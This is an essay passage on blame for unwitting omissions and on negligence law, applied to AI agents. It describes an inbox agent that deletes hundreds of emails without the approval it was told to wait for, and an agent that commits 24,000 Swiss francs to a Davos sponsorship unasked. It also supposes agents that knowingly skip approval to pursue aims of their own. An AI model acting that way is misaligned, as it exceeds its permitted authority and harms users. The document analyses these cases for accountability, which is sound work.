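Philosophers have a separate reason to care whether an omission was deliberate, which is that blame for forgetting is hard to justify. Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, give two statements that excuse a person if they are true. One is "I couldn't help it", and the other is that the person didn't know what would happen and couldn't have been expected to know. Someone who forgets to buy milk seems to have a version of both excuses. The puzzle can be set out in four steps:

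1. A person is to blame for an omission only if they were aware of it and had control over it.
2. Someone who forgets to do something isn't aware of omitting it at the time.
3. They have no control over the omission either, because they can't choose to do something that doesn't come to mind.
4. Therefore, nobody is to blame for forgetting.

Most people think someone can be to blame for an unintentional omission. They blame an owner who forgets a dog in a hot car, for example, even if the owner loves the dog and never decided to leave it there.

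One common reply traces the blame back to an earlier choice. Bonicalzi and De Caro (2022), in *Agency without Action*, use the standard example of a drunk driver who loses control of the car and hits a pedestrian. The driver is responsible because they were still sober when they chose to drink. Similarly, a pilot who takes off without releasing the gust lock, which holds the plane's control surfaces still while it is parked, may be to blame for skipping the checklist.

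Sceptics accept tracing but think it seldom leads to anyone to blame. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, Gideon Rosen, Michael Zimmerman and Neil Levy apply the same test to the earlier choice. If the pilot skipped the checklist without realising that this was wrong, the pilot is to blame only if they were to blame for not realising it, which requires a still earlier choice. The chain has to end with someone doing what they believed at the time to be wrong. Zimmerman and Levy think such moments are rare. Rosen mainly argues that they are hard to identify, because a person who knowingly does wrong looks much like one who loses confidence in their judgement and talks themselves into it. Investigators reading an agent's reasoning trace have a similar problem.

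Nelkin and Rickless (2017), in *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions*, offer a form of tracing that doesn't require an earlier wrong decision. On their view, people can be responsible for an unwitting omission if they had an opportunity to avoid it and were generally aware of the risk. Someone who knows that they forget errands, and who could easily have written "milk" on their hand that morning, had such an opportunity even if they never considered taking it. Responsibility still requires awareness and control, but the person can have had them before the omission, so the second and third steps of the puzzle no longer excuse everyone who forgets.

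Frank is a harder case for tracing. He forgets to turn off his stove and burns down the house. He has never left it on before, and it has never occurred to him to be more careful. Many people would still blame him, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, although he doesn't seem to have ignored a risk at any earlier moment. A defender of tracing could answer that any adult who cooks knows that people sometimes leave stoves on. But if such general knowledge is enough, almost everyone who forgets anything will meet the condition.

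Clarke suggests that a person may be to blame for forgetting even if the blame doesn't trace back to anything earlier. When he forgets to buy milk, he may be directly responsible if nothing unusual made him forget, he was still able to intend to buy it, and he could have bought it if he had intended to. His later work emphasises ordinary mental capacities, such as remembering things and thinking at the right time of what needs doing. A person who has these capacities and falls short of them can be to blame without having noticed the failure. This challenges the third step, because having the capacity to remember may be enough control, even if the person doesn't use it.

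Levy replies that we can reasonably expect people to do only what they could do by explicit reasoning, and that people can't reason from something they aren't aware of. Clarke's supporters then have to explain why it is fair to expect Frank to remember the stove when nothing he was thinking about would have led him to it. They can reply that he remembers it on all other days without any reasoning, so the expectation isn't unfair.

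On Clarke's account, it matters whether an agent that failed to follow a rule could have recalled it. An agent can't recall a rule that its context has lost, however capable the model is. But if it could have recited the rule a minute before the commit, it had the capacity to recall it and didn't use it. This difference doesn't make either agent blameworthy, because it is unclear whether language models can deserve blame at all. But the same accounts apply to the people who designed the harness, set the permissions and gave the instructions.

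### The developer, the operator and the user

Suppose an inbox agent like Yue's has three people behind it. A developer chose a context-summarising method that loses details. An operator, who runs the agent for a company, let it delete email without approval. A user tried it on a small inbox for several weeks, then connected a large one and told it to wait for permission. A summary drops the instruction to wait, and the agent deletes hundreds of emails.

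The developer made a choice that caused the agent to lose instructions, rather than forgetting them, so the puzzle about forgetting does little to excuse the developer. The legal scholars Cooter and Porat argue that because anyone can slip, people can't choose an exact level of care and instead "draw their precaution from a probability distribution". A developer who chooses how an agent summarises its context chooses such a distribution for every user.

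For blame, Nelkin and Rickless require only that the developer was generally aware that summaries can lose instructions, which Anthropic's documentation already warns about, and had some way to reduce the risk, such as keeping the user's messages alongside the summary. On Clarke's account, the developer could be to blame even if the risk never occurred to them, provided they were capable of thinking of it. The sceptics would excuse a developer who sincerely believed the summaries were good enough, but would blame one who released the software believing it was wrong to do so.

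The operator's omission was failing to require approval. Bonicalzi and De Caro describe role responsibility, the obligations that come with a position, such as a head nurse's duties to patients. If running an agent includes deciding what it may do unsupervised, the operator should have considered the delete permission, even if they had never promised to. Clarke could then blame an operator who never thought about the permission. Nelkin and Rickless could do so if the operator knew that agents sometimes act without permission, even if the operator had never heard of compaction. The sceptics would still ask whether the operator knew at some point that they were neglecting their job.

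The user has the best excuse. They gave a clear instruction and had weeks of good results, and few people know that a larger inbox can make an agent lose its instructions. Whether Nelkin and Rickless's condition applies depends on how specific the awareness of risk has to be. Almost every user knows that software can fail, but far fewer know that a small trial can't reveal this failure. Clarke's answer would depend on the user's abilities. An engineer who builds agents could have thought of the difference in inbox size, but an accountant probably couldn't have. The sceptics would excuse either of them unless that person had knowingly done something wrong.

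Even if none of the three deserves blame, someone still has to prevent the next deletion. Bonicalzi and De Caro distinguish responsibility for past events from responsibility that serves to influence future conduct. A sceptic could consistently hold the developer responsible in the second sense, by requiring them to change the summaries, and still deny that they deserve blame for the deleted emails.

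### Negligence in law

Courts can decide negligence without solving the puzzle, because the usual test compares what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done. A defendant can fail this test without having noticed any risk. Legal scholars disagree about whether a single test suits every case. In *A Two-System Theory of Negligence* (2026), excerpted on the weblog Private Law Theory, Christopher Jaeger argues that the reasonable person standard blurs real differences between kinds of negligence. One kind is conscious negligence, where a person knows the risk and unreasonably takes it. This might describe a developer who had read about lost instructions and still chose the cheapest summaries, but not an operator who never considered the delete permission.

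The law firm A&O Shearman reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce sees no conceptual obstacle to applying negligence law to harm from AI. Under English law, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and fell below the required standard, and that this caused a sufficiently foreseeable loss. An AI agent can't be the defendant. It "can owe nothing", as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, so the duty has to fall on someone else, such as whoever deployed it.

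US law on human agents offers a model for the operator's liability. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a rule that makes an employer or other principal liable for negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling the agent", and suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. The operator's decision to allow deletion without approval would be a matter of control, so the rule would apply whether the agent had forgotten the user's instruction or overridden it.

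Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, argues that developers shouldn't escape liability by claiming, as they likely will, that nobody could have foreseen a particular failure. Agents are unpredictable, Abungu says, partly because their developers chose performance over predictability. Abungu wants courts to treat injuries from misalignment, malfunction or misuse as foreseeable in general when they decide whether a developer owed a duty. The developer would then presumably owe the duty whether the agent's omission was a lapse, which would count as malfunction, or deliberate, which would count as misalignment. The proposal covers only personal injury, so it wouldn't apply to deleted email, and courts would still examine the facts closely when deciding whether the developer broke the duty and caused the harm.

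The cause of the omission can matter again at that stage. A claimant usually has to show that the harm probably wouldn't have happened if the defendant had taken proper care. Suppose the claimant accuses the developer of using summaries that lose instructions. If the log shows that the summary dropped the user's instruction, better summaries would probably have saved the email. The inbox experiment suggests a chance of about two in three, although it tested one model and only 20 summaries. If the instruction was still in the context and the agent's trace contains a reason for not waiting, better summaries would have changed nothing, and the claim would probably fail.

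The claim against the operator depends less on the cause. If the delete tool had required a click, the email would have been protected whether the agent forgot to wait or decided not to. The argument that causes don't matter is therefore strongest against whoever left out a safeguard that works in either case, and weaker against someone whose mistake could have led only to a lapse.

Yao would have courts check the log to see whether the user set a goal, whether a chain of steps connects that goal to the harmful act, whether the act was within the agent's permissions, and whether it was high-risk and went ahead without confirmation. For the deleted emails, the answer to all four questions is probably yes. The agent was carrying out the user's task by a means the user hadn't approved, so liability could fall on whoever failed to build in a confirmation step. A user who had knowingly given the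 agent blanket authority would share some of the fault.

Yao applies the same reasoning to a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking opportunity or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent agreed overnight to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). The deal served his goal, but he had no chance to approve it. If the log showed an agent pursuing some new aim of its own, Yao would clear the user and hold the developer strictly liable, without proof of carelessness. Yao's framework therefore still depends on something close to the agent's reasons, though Yao looks for them in the log rather than inside the model. Different rules could apply to an agent that skipped an approval step because the step was no longer in its context and an agent that skipped it to protect an aim of its own.

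Some laws make the agent's reasons less important. According to Yao, California's AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves merely by saying it acted autonomously. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, covers software and holds producers strictly liable for defects. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that courts will presume a defect if the claimant shows damage and the producer withholds technical evidence that the court ordered. Yao similarly proposes that missing logs should count against whoever controlled the logging. Both rules would give companies a reason to keep the records that investigators need to tell unintentional omissions from deliberate ones.

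The kind of liability that should apply to agents is still unsettled. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes that product manufacturers usually face strict liability, while service providers are usually judged under negligence, which asks whether they took reasonable care. It suggests that agents become more like services as they gain autonomy, which would favour negligence. An article excerpted by The ALI Adviser also favours negligence for companies that build general-purpose models, because it is flexible enough to cover the many ways such models can cause harm. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes the lack of established doctrine for failures by autonomous agents as an open problem.

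Under a negligence rule, an investigation can also change what a reasonable person should do next. The rule in *Governing AI Agents* covers "retaining" an agent as well as selecting it. Suppose the operator responds to the first deletion by adding a reminder but leaves the delete permission in place. That may be reasonable if the log shows that a summary lost the instruction. But if the trace shows that the agent remembered the instruction and decided not to wait, the same response would be much harder to defend after a second deletion.
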